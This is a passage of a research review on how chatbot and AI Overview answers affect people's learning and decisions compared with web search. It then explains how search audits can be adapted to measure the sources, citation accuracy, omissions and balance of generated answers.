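A chatbot can also help people find things in a long document. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested this in *BallotBot* with 1,463 California voters in October 2024, before referendums on the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for theft and drug crimes. The state's official voter guide is 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each proposal. Half the participants received the guide's pages on one proposal, and the other half received BallotBot, a chatbot that used GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from the guide. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz with their source on the screen.

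BallotBot users and guide readers both got about 82% right on basic questions, which the guide answers in its first page or two. On questions about material later in the guide, BallotBot users got 89% right and guide readers 76%. BallotBot users answered these harder questions about seven seconds faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis gave less weight to very slow answers.

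On the harder questions, BallotBot reduced overconfidence by 55%. Ash and colleagues, who define overconfidence as being highly certain of a wrong answer, conclude that people became better at judging their own performance. A simpler explanation is that people had fewer wrong answers to be certain about, since wrong answers fell by 56% while average confidence hardly changed.

About a third of the messages to BallotBot contained a pasted quiz question, so the scores partly reflect how well the chatbot answered rather than what people learned. Participants took another quiz a week later without their source, and both groups got about 66% right.

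Some participants had gone back to their source during that week. Those who returned to BallotBot scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than other BallotBot users. Those who returned to the guide did no better than other guide readers, but their reasons for how they planned to vote scored 0.83 points higher on a ten-point scale. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help people answer questions about a policy without understanding it well enough to justify a decision.

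The evidence for this is weak. People chose whether to go back, and those who did may have been more interested to begin with. People who returned to BallotBot also gave somewhat better reasons, by 0.37 points, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

BallotBot encouraged people to explore. When participants could look up a question of their own, BallotBot users spent 44 seconds on it and guide readers spent 25 seconds, but the BallotBot users were no more likely to find an answer. At the end, 11.6% of BallotBot users opened the material on another proposal, compared with 6.8% of guide readers.

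This experiment compared a chatbot with a single guide, not a list of search results. California officials had compiled the guide, with impartial analysis and arguments from both sides, so neither group had to decide which sources to trust. The results show how useful a generated answer can be when someone else has chosen the sources well.

### Shallower knowledge from the same facts

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, studied what people could do with their knowledge, rather than whether they could recognise a correct statement in a quiz. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people researched a practical topic for as long as they liked, using either a language model or ordinary Google results, and then wrote advice for a friend.

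The first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) asked 1,104 people to find out how to plant a vegetable garden. Across the experiments, people who used a language model spent less time learning, said they had learned less and put less thought into the advice they then wrote. It was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like the advice others in their group wrote. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated such advice without knowing which tool the writer had used. They found advice based on a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025).

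When Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a series of linked web pages or as a single summary, those who read the summary gave shallower advice. Less varied information from ChatGPT therefore can't fully explain the difference between it and Google. They also found that Google's AI Overview led to shallower advice than Google's ordinary results, so the effect is not limited to chatbots.

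Adding links to the answer didn't help much. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* describes an experiment with about 800 people, some of whom used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four of those users clicked any links, and the group's knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary search.

Melumad attributes the difference to "friction" in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Choosing links from a list, reading pages and combining what they find helps people form their own understanding of the topic, and a summary removes the need for that work. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, also found that when students researched a scientific question, using language models reduced both their mental effort and the depth of their inquiry.

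Written advice is an imperfect measure of knowledge, though, because it also depends on motivation. Someone may write only three sentences about tomatoes because they know little or because they don't feel like writing more. Hedrih notes that participants earned the same however good their advice was. The friend gets worse advice either way, but an unmotivated writer might do better if the advice mattered more.

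### Less time, or less learning per minute?

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that AI can change both how long people spend on a topic and how much they learn in that time. Melumad and Yun let people stop when they liked, and those who used a language model stopped sooner, so either effect could explain the shallower advice.

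To isolate the second effect, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes each to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. All could use the web, and some could also use AI, including ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On a test taken without any help, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their new, unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

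These students had to explain a topic in their own words, so the result counts against the idea that generated answers always lead to shallow knowledge. But they had both AI and search, and spent a slightly larger share of their time reading and searching than the other students. They also knew that they would be tested and that their results would affect their pay.

How students used AI may also have mattered. Those who mainly asked it to explain things kept their advantage after a week, while those who mainly had it write for them did not. However, the second group was only 9% of AI users, or about seven students, and they chose to use AI that way rather than being assigned to.

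*Search or Chat?* reports a direct test of whether chatbots reduce depth. Its 194 participants listed arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after using either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The researchers predicted that chatbot users would add fewer new arguments and reason less critically about their own position, but neither difference was significant. Chatbot users spent longer with their tool, unlike those in Melumad and Yun's experiments. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

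*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) describes another small experiment, in which people who used ChatGPT scored lower on a knowledge test than people who used Google. The difference was not significant (p = 0.069), and the p-value appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.14.

The results suggest that much of the loss comes from stopping early. In the British trials, chatbot users spent about as long on a topic as search users and learned about as much. This comparison between different experiments is only suggestive, and the effort of combining sources could matter too. But people searching at home can stop whenever they like and seldom have a test to prepare for, so they are more like Melumad and Yun's participants than like the undergraduates.

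### Decisions when the answer is wrong

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans in spring 2023 to choose five times between two SUVs for a delivery business. The right choice was the vehicle with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The others used a tool running GPT-3.5, which answered from its training data and gave no sources.

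The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model often gave the wrong cargo space for the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. It reported the figure with the rear seats up, when the task called for the figure with the seats folded down.

| | Links | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
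| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The small difference on the first four pairs could be due to chance. On the fifth pair, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 received a correct answer and chose correctly. None of the 27 tried to check the wrong answer with another query. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

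Whether people received a correct answer depended on how they asked. Most people who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who broke the task into four or more queries all received accurate figures, so they never saw the error.

Because everyone followed the tool, its users were exactly as accurate as its answers. People with links were right 93% of the time on the fifth pair. On this kind of task, people using a tool that was right more often than that would make better decisions, and take about half as long, even if they never checked its answers. But they would be no better at noticing its remaining errors.

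### Highlighting uncertain figures

Spatharioti and colleagues then tried to make errors easier to notice, in an experiment with 120 people. They used an older model, GPT-3, because it gave a probability for each piece of text it produced. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red. A second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw no colours.

When the model was likely to make a mistake on a pair, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. They did not significantly change how people rated their experience or the tool's reliability.

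The improvement probably overstates what highlighting could achieve in a real search engine. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one about that pair, so a second query could correct the mistake, whereas an ordinary model might repeat it. They also acknowledge that a model's probabilities may not match how often it is right. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle.

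### What would change if every answer were correct?

None of these experiments used the models that people search with in late 2026. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and even GPT-5 mini dates from 2025. Google's search now uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is far more capable and bases its answers on retrieved pages, so it should be much less likely to get the size of a popular car wrong.

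The last column of the table gives the likely result if every generated answer were correct. It is an inference from how each experiment worked, not something the researchers measured.

| Study | AI system | Compared with | Result with AI | If every answer were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | Search engine | Similar factual beliefs | Similar or better |
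| Taylor and Richey | ChatGPT | Google | Similar learning, better comprehension | Similar or better |
| Ash and colleagues | GPT-4o mini with the voter guide | Voter guide | Better quiz scores, but not a week later | Larger gain at first, which would probably still fade |
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT, AI Overview, prepared summary | Google results or linked pages | Shallower, more generic advice | Little change |
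| Contractor and Reyes | Mainly GPT-4o, alongside the web | The web without AI | Better test scores and essays | Similar or better |
| *Search or Chat?* | GPT-5 mini | Search engine | No clear difference in arguments or reasoning | Probably little change |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Bing links | Faster, but worse choices when the model erred | Faster, with no such errors |

The gains and losses can both be real because the researchers measured different things. Suppose an accurate answer says that magnesium does little for night cramps in older adults. Someone who reads only that answer can mark the statement as true just as reliably as someone who has read several pages on the subject, so Luettgau and colleagues would find no difference between them. If a pregnant friend then asks for advice, only the second person may be able to tell her that the trials in pregnancy disagree,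 which is closer to what Melumad and Yun measured. If the answer had misreported the trials, the second person might also have noticed that it conflicted with another page, a kind of protection that the people with only GPT-3.5 lacked.

Better models would reduce the need for that protection, but they would not necessarily restore the lost depth. In the experiment with identical facts, people who read the summary still wrote shallower advice than people who read the linked pages. A correct answer gives people a true belief sooner, and whether they also need to understand the reasons for it is partly a philosophical question. Someone who only wants to know which SUV has more room may lose nothing by reading only the answer.

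## How can an audit built for ranked results be adapted to generated answers?

The experiments described so far tested answers that researchers had chosen, written or slanted. Finding out which answers people normally get requires a search audit, in which researchers send a search engine many queries and measure what comes back. Researchers developed this method for ranked results. Much of it still works for generated answers, but the scoring has to change.

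### The classic search audit

Search audits descend from tests for racial discrimination in housing, which US government economists developed in the 1970s. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing online platforms in a similar way.

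One of their examples is SABRE, a flight-booking system owned by American Airlines. The airline's employees learned that users tended to choose the first flight listed even when it wasn't the best, and the company adjusted the display rules to favour its own flights. In 1984, US regulators required such systems to disclose how they ordered flights.

Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would be enough for a modern search engine, because its code is too complex to interpret just by reading it and its behaviour also depends on the data it processes. They compare five ways to investigate a platform.

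| Design | What researchers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Examine the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and code alone may not reveal its effects |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect their normal searches | Without controlled conditions, causes are hard to establish |
| Scraping audit | Send repeated queries with a script | It may break the platform's terms, and scripts don't behave like users |
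| Sock puppet audit | Have programs pose as different users | It feeds false data to the platform and carries legal risks |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pay or ask people to run chosen searches | Recruiting enough people can be expensive |

They consider the crowdsourced audit the most promising, partly because paying people to run searches is less likely to break the law than using a program to run them.

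The studies in earlier sections used several of these designs. Robertson and colleagues collected volunteers' own searches through a browser extension. Xu and colleagues used a script that opened a new browser without cookies or history for every query, so that earlier searches could not influence the results.

An auditor also has to choose the queries. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) started with a public collection of 24,069 queries and conversations from people using generative search. They kept informational queries in English, sorted them by topic and removed those without a clear link to the United States. This left 257 queries on politics and 175 on health. Real queries include wording a researcher might not invent, such as "can i use zofran and bisacodyl together".

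Two people may get different results for the same query because the search engine personalises results, because its index changed between the two searches, or because the queries went to different data centres. Hannak and colleagues (2013) separated these causes in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* by pairing each real account with control accounts that sent the same query at the same time from the same place.

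Any difference between the results of two identical control accounts is noise. If 6% of their results differ, and 15% differ between a real account and a control, personalisation accounts for about 9 percentage points of the latter difference. Hannak and colleagues applied their method to real Google accounts and found that 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) studied political searches in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*.

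The last step is to score the results, often giving more weight to those near the top because people click them more. Suppose five of ten results recommend magnesium for cramps. Without weights, they make up 50% of the list. If each result counts for 1 divided by its rank, those five make up 78% of the total weight in the top five places and 22% in the bottom five.

### What breaks when the output is prose

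A generated answer has no ranks to weight, and its sentences can't simply be weighted by position, since the conclusion may come last and someone may read all of a short answer. The links beside it are ordered, but an auditor can learn little from that order about what the answer claims. Two answers can cite the same pages and support different conclusions, as the two versions of the magnesium answer did. An auditor therefore has to examine claims as well as links.

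The wording of a generated answer can also change each time someone repeats a query. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), which shares its main title with the 2014 paper, describes content selected by algorithms as dynamic and ephemeral. An auditor of ranked results could at least return to the linked pages, but a generated answer is lost unless someone saves it.

Omissions are even harder to detect. An auditor can check whether a ranked list is missing an important review of trials by searching for the review's address. A generated answer may cite that review for a minor point but leave out its main finding, with no sign in the text that anything is missing.

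Conversations multiply the number of answers to check. If a user could ask any of three follow-up questions after each answer, three rounds of follow-ups would produce 27 conversations, and running each one ten times would take 270 runs. Allaham and Diakopoulos treated every question in a conversation as a separate query, and acknowledge this as a limitation. Treating questions separately keeps an audit manageable, but a follow-up such as "what about people over 70?" means little without the question before it.

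### Comparing sources across lists and runs

The simplest new measure compares only the sources, not the answer's prose. Jaccard similarity is the number of pages that two sets share, divided by the number of different pages in the two sets together. If a ranked list has 10 results, an answer cites 8 pages and 3 pages appear in both, there are 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 different pages, so the similarity is 3/15, or 0.20. The highest possible similarity for sets of these sizes is 8/10, or 0.80, which occurs when every cited page is on the list.

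Jaccard similarity takes no account of order. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, compares ordered lists and gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = (1 − *p*)(*A*₁ + *pA*₂ + *p*²*A*₃ + …),

where *A*₁ is the proportion of pages that the lists share in first place, *A*₂ the proportion they share in the first two places, and so on. A smaller *p* puts more weight on the top. Grossman and colleagues set *p* at 0.9. With that value, swapping the top two pages in otherwise identical lists lowers RBO from 1 to 0.90, while swapping the third and fourth lowers it only to 0.97. Jaccard similarity would be 1 in both cases.

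Both measures need a baseline for noise, as personalisation did. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same query twice at the same time, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.78 for ranked results and 0.66 for AI Overviews. A similarity of 0.20 between a list and an overview should be compared with these figures rather than with 1, and it is still very low. Similarity between two overviews fell to 0.55 when one search came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer.

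Auditing claims also requires running each query repeatedly. If a claim appears in 20% of answers to a query, a single run will miss it 80% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that ten will all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With fourteen runs, the chance falls below 5%.

Finding a claim takes fewer runs than measuring how often it appears. If a claim appears in two of ten runs, the 95% interval for its true frequency is about 3% to 56%.

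Testing only one wording of a question also understates how much answers vary between people. Grossman and colleagues made trivial changes to queries, such as adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's". For AI Overviews, the RBO between the sources returned for the original and edited queries was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of the same query. When the sources differed more, the text usually did too. An audit therefore needs several wordings of each question and several runs of each wording.

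### From users' complaints to automatic measures

Source overlap doesn't show whether an answer represents its sources correctly. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) addressed this in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* by measuring citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their own citations. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Grossman and colleagues report that about 25% of citations in that early audit did not support their statements.

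In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked users what else goes wrong. They watched 21 people with technical expertise compare Google's ranked results with answers from Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. In one 40-minute round, participants asked questions from their own field, which helped them recognise poor answers. In another, they asked about disputes they had an opinion on, with some questions phrased to favour their side and others to oppose it.

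The researchers sorted the participants' comments into 16 findings. All 21 participants noticed citations that didn't support the text, and 19 found that answers to debate questions tended to take the side the question implied. Twelve found that apparently separate sources had the same content.

Participants opened an average of 3.8 sources with Google and about one with the answer engines. With the answer engines, they opened 1.72 sources when the question went against their own opinion and 0.48 when it matched. But the researchers had asked them to examine the results in depth, so these figures are probably higher than in everyday use. They also don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

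*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), an earlier version of this work, combined the user study with eight automatic measures based on its findings and applied the measures to 909 answers. The conference paper leaves them out, but *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used them again on newer systems. The measures don't cover complaints about the interface, such as being unable to remove a source, because software can't detect these problems from the text, citations and cited pages.

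DeepTRACE breaks an answer into statements and builds two grids. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources actually support it. The paper's example has seven statements and five sources. One statement contains no relevant information, which leaves these six:

| Statement | Sources it cites | Does a cited source support it? | Does any listed source support it? |
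|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | No | No |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No | Yes |

Four of the seven citations are correct, so citation precision (which DeepTRACE calls citation accuracy) is 4/7, or 57%. Four of the six statements have a supporting citation, so recall is 4/6, or 67%. Of the two that don't, only one has no support anywhere in the listed sources. The other, statement 6, is supported by a page that the answer lists but doesn't cite at that point. The statement may well be true, but a reader who follows its link won't find the evidence.

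DeepTRACE also measures citation thoroughness, the share of possible correct citations that the answer includes. The grid contains ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 40%. A low score isn't always a fault, since one good citation may be enough to support a statement.

Another measure, source necessity, counts how many of the listed sources an answer needs. This can expose padding, such as five links to copies of one press release. But the paper's algorithm finds a minimum vertex cover, which can give the wrong number. Suppose one page supports three statements and three other pages each support one of them. The first page is enough by itself, but the minimum vertex cover has three members. Anyone who reuses this measure should instead find the smallest set of pages that together support every statement backed by at least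 one page.

### Breaking answers into atomic claims

The sentence "Magnesium is safe for most people and prevents night cramps" contains two claims, and a source might support only the first. To check such claims separately, Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into atomic claims. They rewrote each claim to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with "magnesium", and used a language model to compare the claim with the cited pages.

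The model gave each claim one of five labels:

- **Clear:** a cited page states the claim directly.
- **Vague:** the pages support it only in broader or less specific terms.
- **Ambiguous:** the pages conflict.
- **Incorrect:** a page contradicts the claim. One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.
- **Omitted:** none of the cited pages supports the claim.

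The last label means that support for the claim is missing from the text the researchers collected, not that the overview left something out or that the claim is false. Xu and colleagues could read only the opening of some paywalled articles, and they excluded pages on social media sites, so some claims with this label may have had support in text the model was not given.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

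Checking each claim in an answer can't reveal what the answer omits. Pooling answers from many runs helps, because the auditor can see which points appear in some answers but not in others. To find points that every answer omits, the auditor needs a checklist prepared in advance.

Suppose a checklist for the invented magnesium evidence has five points: little benefit in older adults, conflicting trials in pregnancy, the possible value of stretching, side effects, and when to see a doctor. The answer that calls the evidence "mixed" and recommends stretching covers one point clearly, or 20%. The alternative answer, which describes the trials in each group, covers two, or 40%. Both answers could have perfect citation precision and recall.

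A checklist reflects how its writer weighed the sources. Auditors can limit the writer's influence by having two specialists work independently and by publishing the checklist before collecting any answers. Even so, someone who disagrees with the specialists could reasonably reject the coverage score.

For disputed questions, DeepTRACE uses a simpler test, which counts an answer as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. An answer with nine statements in favour and one against would pass. A finer measure is the difference between the two numbers divided by their sum, which here gives (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8, on a scale where 0 is an even split. The auditor should then compare the answer's balance with the balance of the evidence, because an even split can be misleading. If most good trials find no benefit, for example, giving each side equal space would misrepresent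 them.

The wording of the query affects this measure too. One DeepTRACE question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which asks for only one side of the argument. A one-sided reply may be a failure to challenge the question, or it may be what the user wanted. Asking neutral and opposite versions of the question would show how much of the slant comes from the query.

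### Undisclosed ties between a source and its subject

A citation can support an answer's text even when the answer omits relevant information about the source. For example, an answer might recommend magnesium based on a supplement shop's claim without mentioning that the shop sells it. To detect such omissions, *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether the source has a relationship with the subject of the query (*I*), whether the answer adopts the source's claim (*A*), whether the relationship matters for interpreting that claim (*M*), and whether the answer discloses the relationship (*D*).

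Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0. The result is

*R* = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*).

For the undisclosed shop, *R* is 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the omission is material. If the answer says that the advice comes from a company that sells magnesium, *D* becomes 1 and *R* becomes 0.

If the auditor lacks evidence on any of the four questions, the case stays unresolved, so the auditor cannot treat a failure to find a tie as proof of independence. Each question has three possible values, which makes 81 combinations. One is an omission, 15 are not, and 65 are unresolved.

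However, the rule is stricter than logic requires. Once an auditor knows that the answer did not adopt the source's claim, *R* must be 0, whatever the answers to the other questions are. A rule that accepted such shortcuts would resolve 66 combinations instead of 16. If auditors leave these negatives unresolved and calculate a rate from the resolved cases alone, they will overstate how common omissions are.

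Zhou and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, have tested only whether their software applies the rules correctly to made-up records. They have not yet shown that people can answer the four questions consistently about real pages. People will probably disagree most about whether a relationship matters.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Large audits use language models to judge whether sources support the claims in an answer, because human judges would take too long and cost too much. In DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between the model's judgements and human ones on 100 checks. If supported and unsupported claims were equally common and errors were equally likely in both directions, the model and the human judges would agree 81% of the time. The 2024 version reports the same correlation for an older model, GPT-4o, so the researchers may not have repeated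 the check for GPT-5, the grader in the newer audit.

Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a rate. Suppose 10% of claims are really unsupported. A grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of supported claims. It will flag 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5% of all claims, and a third of those flags will be wrong. If a human check has measured the grader's error rates, an auditor can recover the true figure:

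(0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10.

Grading errors can also build up when an answer lists many sources. DeepTRACE counts a statement as unsupported only if the grader finds no support in any of them. If the grader wrongly sees support 5% of the time and its errors are independent, an unsupported statement has a 5% chance of being counted as supported with one source and a 40% chance with ten. An answer could therefore score better just by listing more links.

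Xu and colleagues validated their method more thoroughly. Two people checked the claims that the model had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 1.7% of the claims were faulty, but the model had missed about 17% of the facts in the overviews, and nobody knows how well the sources supported those missed facts. In a separate check of 100 support labels, 20 of each kind, people agreed with the model on 98.

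That result is strong, but 20 checks per label are too few to estimate error rates precisely. The model was wrong about one of the 20 "clear" labels, so its true error rate for that label could be anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. Because "clear" was by far the most common label, auditors should check a much larger sample of it.

### What outside researchers can't see

Outside auditors have limited access to the system, and better graders would not change that. An auditor can save the answer and its links, but cannot see the extra searches Google ran, the pages it retrieved but did not cite, or which model wrote a particular overview. When an answer leaves out an important review, the auditor can detect the omission but cannot tell whether the system failed to find the review or found it and did not use it.

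Even the visible parts of an answer take work to collect. Venkit and colleagues wrote scripts to operate a browser because the companies' official APIs didn't supply all the text, citations and links they needed. About 15% of the cited pages were unavailable or behind a paywall. Xu and colleagues had to deal with Google's changing page code and with tests designed to block automated visitors.

A commercial data service can make collection easier, but its results may differ from what users see. Grossman and colleagues compared such a service with a signed-in browser on 100 queries. For AI Overviews, the average rank-biased overlap (RBO) between the service and the browser was 0.67, the same as between two collections from the service. This supports using the service to collect source lists, although the signed-in browser belonged to only one researcher.

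In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues also warned that automated collection could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the act. The US Supreme Court has since read the act more narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but companies can still prohibit scraping in their terms and block it. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can instead request internal data from very large search engines to study certain risks. Such data could show which pages a system retrieved and rejected, which scraping cannot reveal.

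### A complete audit of one health question

An audit of the query "does magnesium help leg cramps at night" could combine these measures with a test of what readers believe afterwards. The numbers below are illustrative.

Before collecting any answers, two specialists would independently review the evidence and agree on a checklist. They would also estimate how likely magnesium is to noticeably benefit a typical older adult. Suppose they settle on 15%.

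The auditors would then write 12 queries, four mentioning no particular group, four about older adults and four about pregnancy. Each set of four would contain a neutral question, a string of keywords, a question that assumes magnesium works and one that assumes it doesn't. Two identical fresh browsers would each send every query ten times over two weeks, for a total of 240 saved results pages. A claim that appears in 20% of answers to a query would have about a 1% chance of not appearing in any of that query's 20 runs.

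The same queries would go to AI Mode, followed by one of two follow-up questions chosen at random: "who says so?" or "does that apply to people over 70?" This samples the ways a conversation could continue without covering them all. A group of volunteers would also run the 12 queries from their own accounts, to check whether the results from the fresh browsers are typical.

A language model would split the answers into claims and check them against the cited pages. People would recheck several hundred of its judgements, including many claims it had labelled as supported, so that the auditors could correct the rates for the model's errors. The auditors would report source overlap, citation precision and recall, coverage of the checklist, balance and undisclosed ties, and how much each varied between identical runs.

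For the belief test, they would recruit 1,200 people over 60 who get night cramps and randomly divide them into four equal groups. One would see saved results pages with the AI Overview, another would see the same pages with the overview removed, and a third would see only AI Mode answers. The fourth would see nothing, which would show how much people's answers change just from being asked twice. Each reader in the other groups would get a randomly chosen saved page, so common and rare versions of the generated answer would appear about as often as in real searches. The links would work, and readers could stop whenever they liked.

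Before and after reading, and again a week later, participants would estimate from 0 to 100 how likely magnesium is to help someone like them. Since the specialists' estimate is 15, a reader who moves from 70 to 30 ends up 40 points closer to it, while one who moves from 20 to 45 ends up 25 points further away. Participants would also say whether they would buy the tablets, and they would write advice for a pregnant friend, which would test whether they had noticed that the evidence differs between groups. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the evidence to everyone.

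With 300 people per group, the test could reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation. To learn which omissions matter, the auditors could show each new reader one of two versions of an answer, identical except that one leaves out a single sentence, such as the one about trials in older adults. If readers who don't see that sentence estimate their chance of benefit at 45% and those who do estimate it at 20%, the omission has misled people, even if every citation in the answer is correct.

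## Which sources do generated answers use, and do they report them correctly?

Each published audit covers only part of that design, but the largest use tens of thousands of queries. The audits show that AI Overviews take many of their sources from outside the top results and usually report them correctly, although the cited pages don't support about one claim in nine. All the audits predate the model Google introduced in November 2026.

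### Sources from outside the ranked results

Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. AI Overviews cited 9.2 pages on average, and the first page of ranked results contained 8.8. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was 0.18, or about three pages in common. Repeated overviews for the same query are much more alike, so random variation can't explain a figure this low. The similarity between overviews and answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model was even lower, at 0.11.

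Two other audits counted websites instead of individual pages, which makes a match more likely. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ranked results with five generative systems on 4,706 queries. Xu and colleagues used 55,393 trending queries.

| Audit | Date | Ranked results searched for a match | Share of an overview's sources found there |
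|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | First page, same page | About 30% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | Top 10, same website | 47% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | Top 100, same website | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Top 10, same website | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Everything on the first page, same website | 70.2% |

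The 30% is an estimate based on the Jaccard similarity and the average number of sources. The two figures for the top ten are nearly equal, even though one audit used a mix of general, political, scientific and shopping queries and the other used trending queries. About half of the websites cited in an overview therefore do not appear in the top ten results. The last row is higher because the first pages in that audit had about 32 links each, including videos and social media posts. The remaining 29.8% of cited websites did not appear on those pages.

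A different set of sources isn't necessarily worse. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ranked results with Bing's for 100 queries and found less overlap between them than between Google's ranked results and its overviews. People who switch search engines also get different sources, but they can still see and compare them.

In the same audit, overviews were more likely than ranked results to use sites that Google owns, especially YouTube, and less likely to use government and educational sites. The thousand most popular websites supplied 52.7% of first-ranked results but only 40.0% of the sources listed first in overviews. When all sources were counted, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points.

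Aral and colleagues found the opposite for popularity. In their data from 2024 and 2025, overviews linked to the top thousand sites more often than ranked results did. They used a different popularity ranking and averaged over many countries, and either difference could explain the conflict. They also conclude that overviews link less to the least-visited sites, but this is doubtful because about 23% of the overviews' sources were missing from the list of the million most popular sites, compared with 21% of the sources in ranked results. The evidence that AI Overviews concentrate attention on a few large websites is therefore weak.

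Zhang, Ye and colleagues (*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, 2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI systems and to Google and Bing in July and August 2025. The AI systems, which included ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Mode, cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for the two search engines. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% appeared only in the AI systems' answers, 38% in both groups' results and the rest only in the search engines' results. These percentages count a site cited once the same as Wikipedia, and six systems have more chances than two to turn up an obscure site. They therefore show how wide the range of sources is across AI systems, but not how much a typical answer's sources differ from a search engine's.

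### Answers from the model's memory

Some answers cite no sources because the model wrote them from what it learned in training. Kirsten and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One always searched the web and cited a median of four pages. The other decided whether to search and cited a median of zero.

Answering without searching can work well for stable facts. When the researchers asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, the version with optional search answered every question correctly without searching. AI Overviews cited about six pages per question and made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. Retrieval probably contributed to that error, because many pages about "Georgia" are about the US state.

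A model's memory is much less reliable for recent events. In September 2025, people were searching for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death. The same model that had answered every question about capitals correctly wrote that he was alive. Its answers to trending queries covered 51% of the relevant points that the researchers identified, compared with 72% for the version that always searched and 67% for the extracts in Google's ranked results.

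Some chatbots often gave answers without citations. Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of answers from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, cited no websites, as did 38% of Gemini's. AI Overviews nearly always have links, and every overview that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 had at least one. But Aral and colleagues had earlier found references in only 50% of overviews on Covid queries, compared with 92% on other topics. They used just 74 Covid queries but repeated them in many countries.

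### Are the cited sources more or less credible?

Three audits of AI Overviews appear to disagree about source credibility. Two used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which classes media outlets as high, medium or low credibility. The third used PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1.0, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

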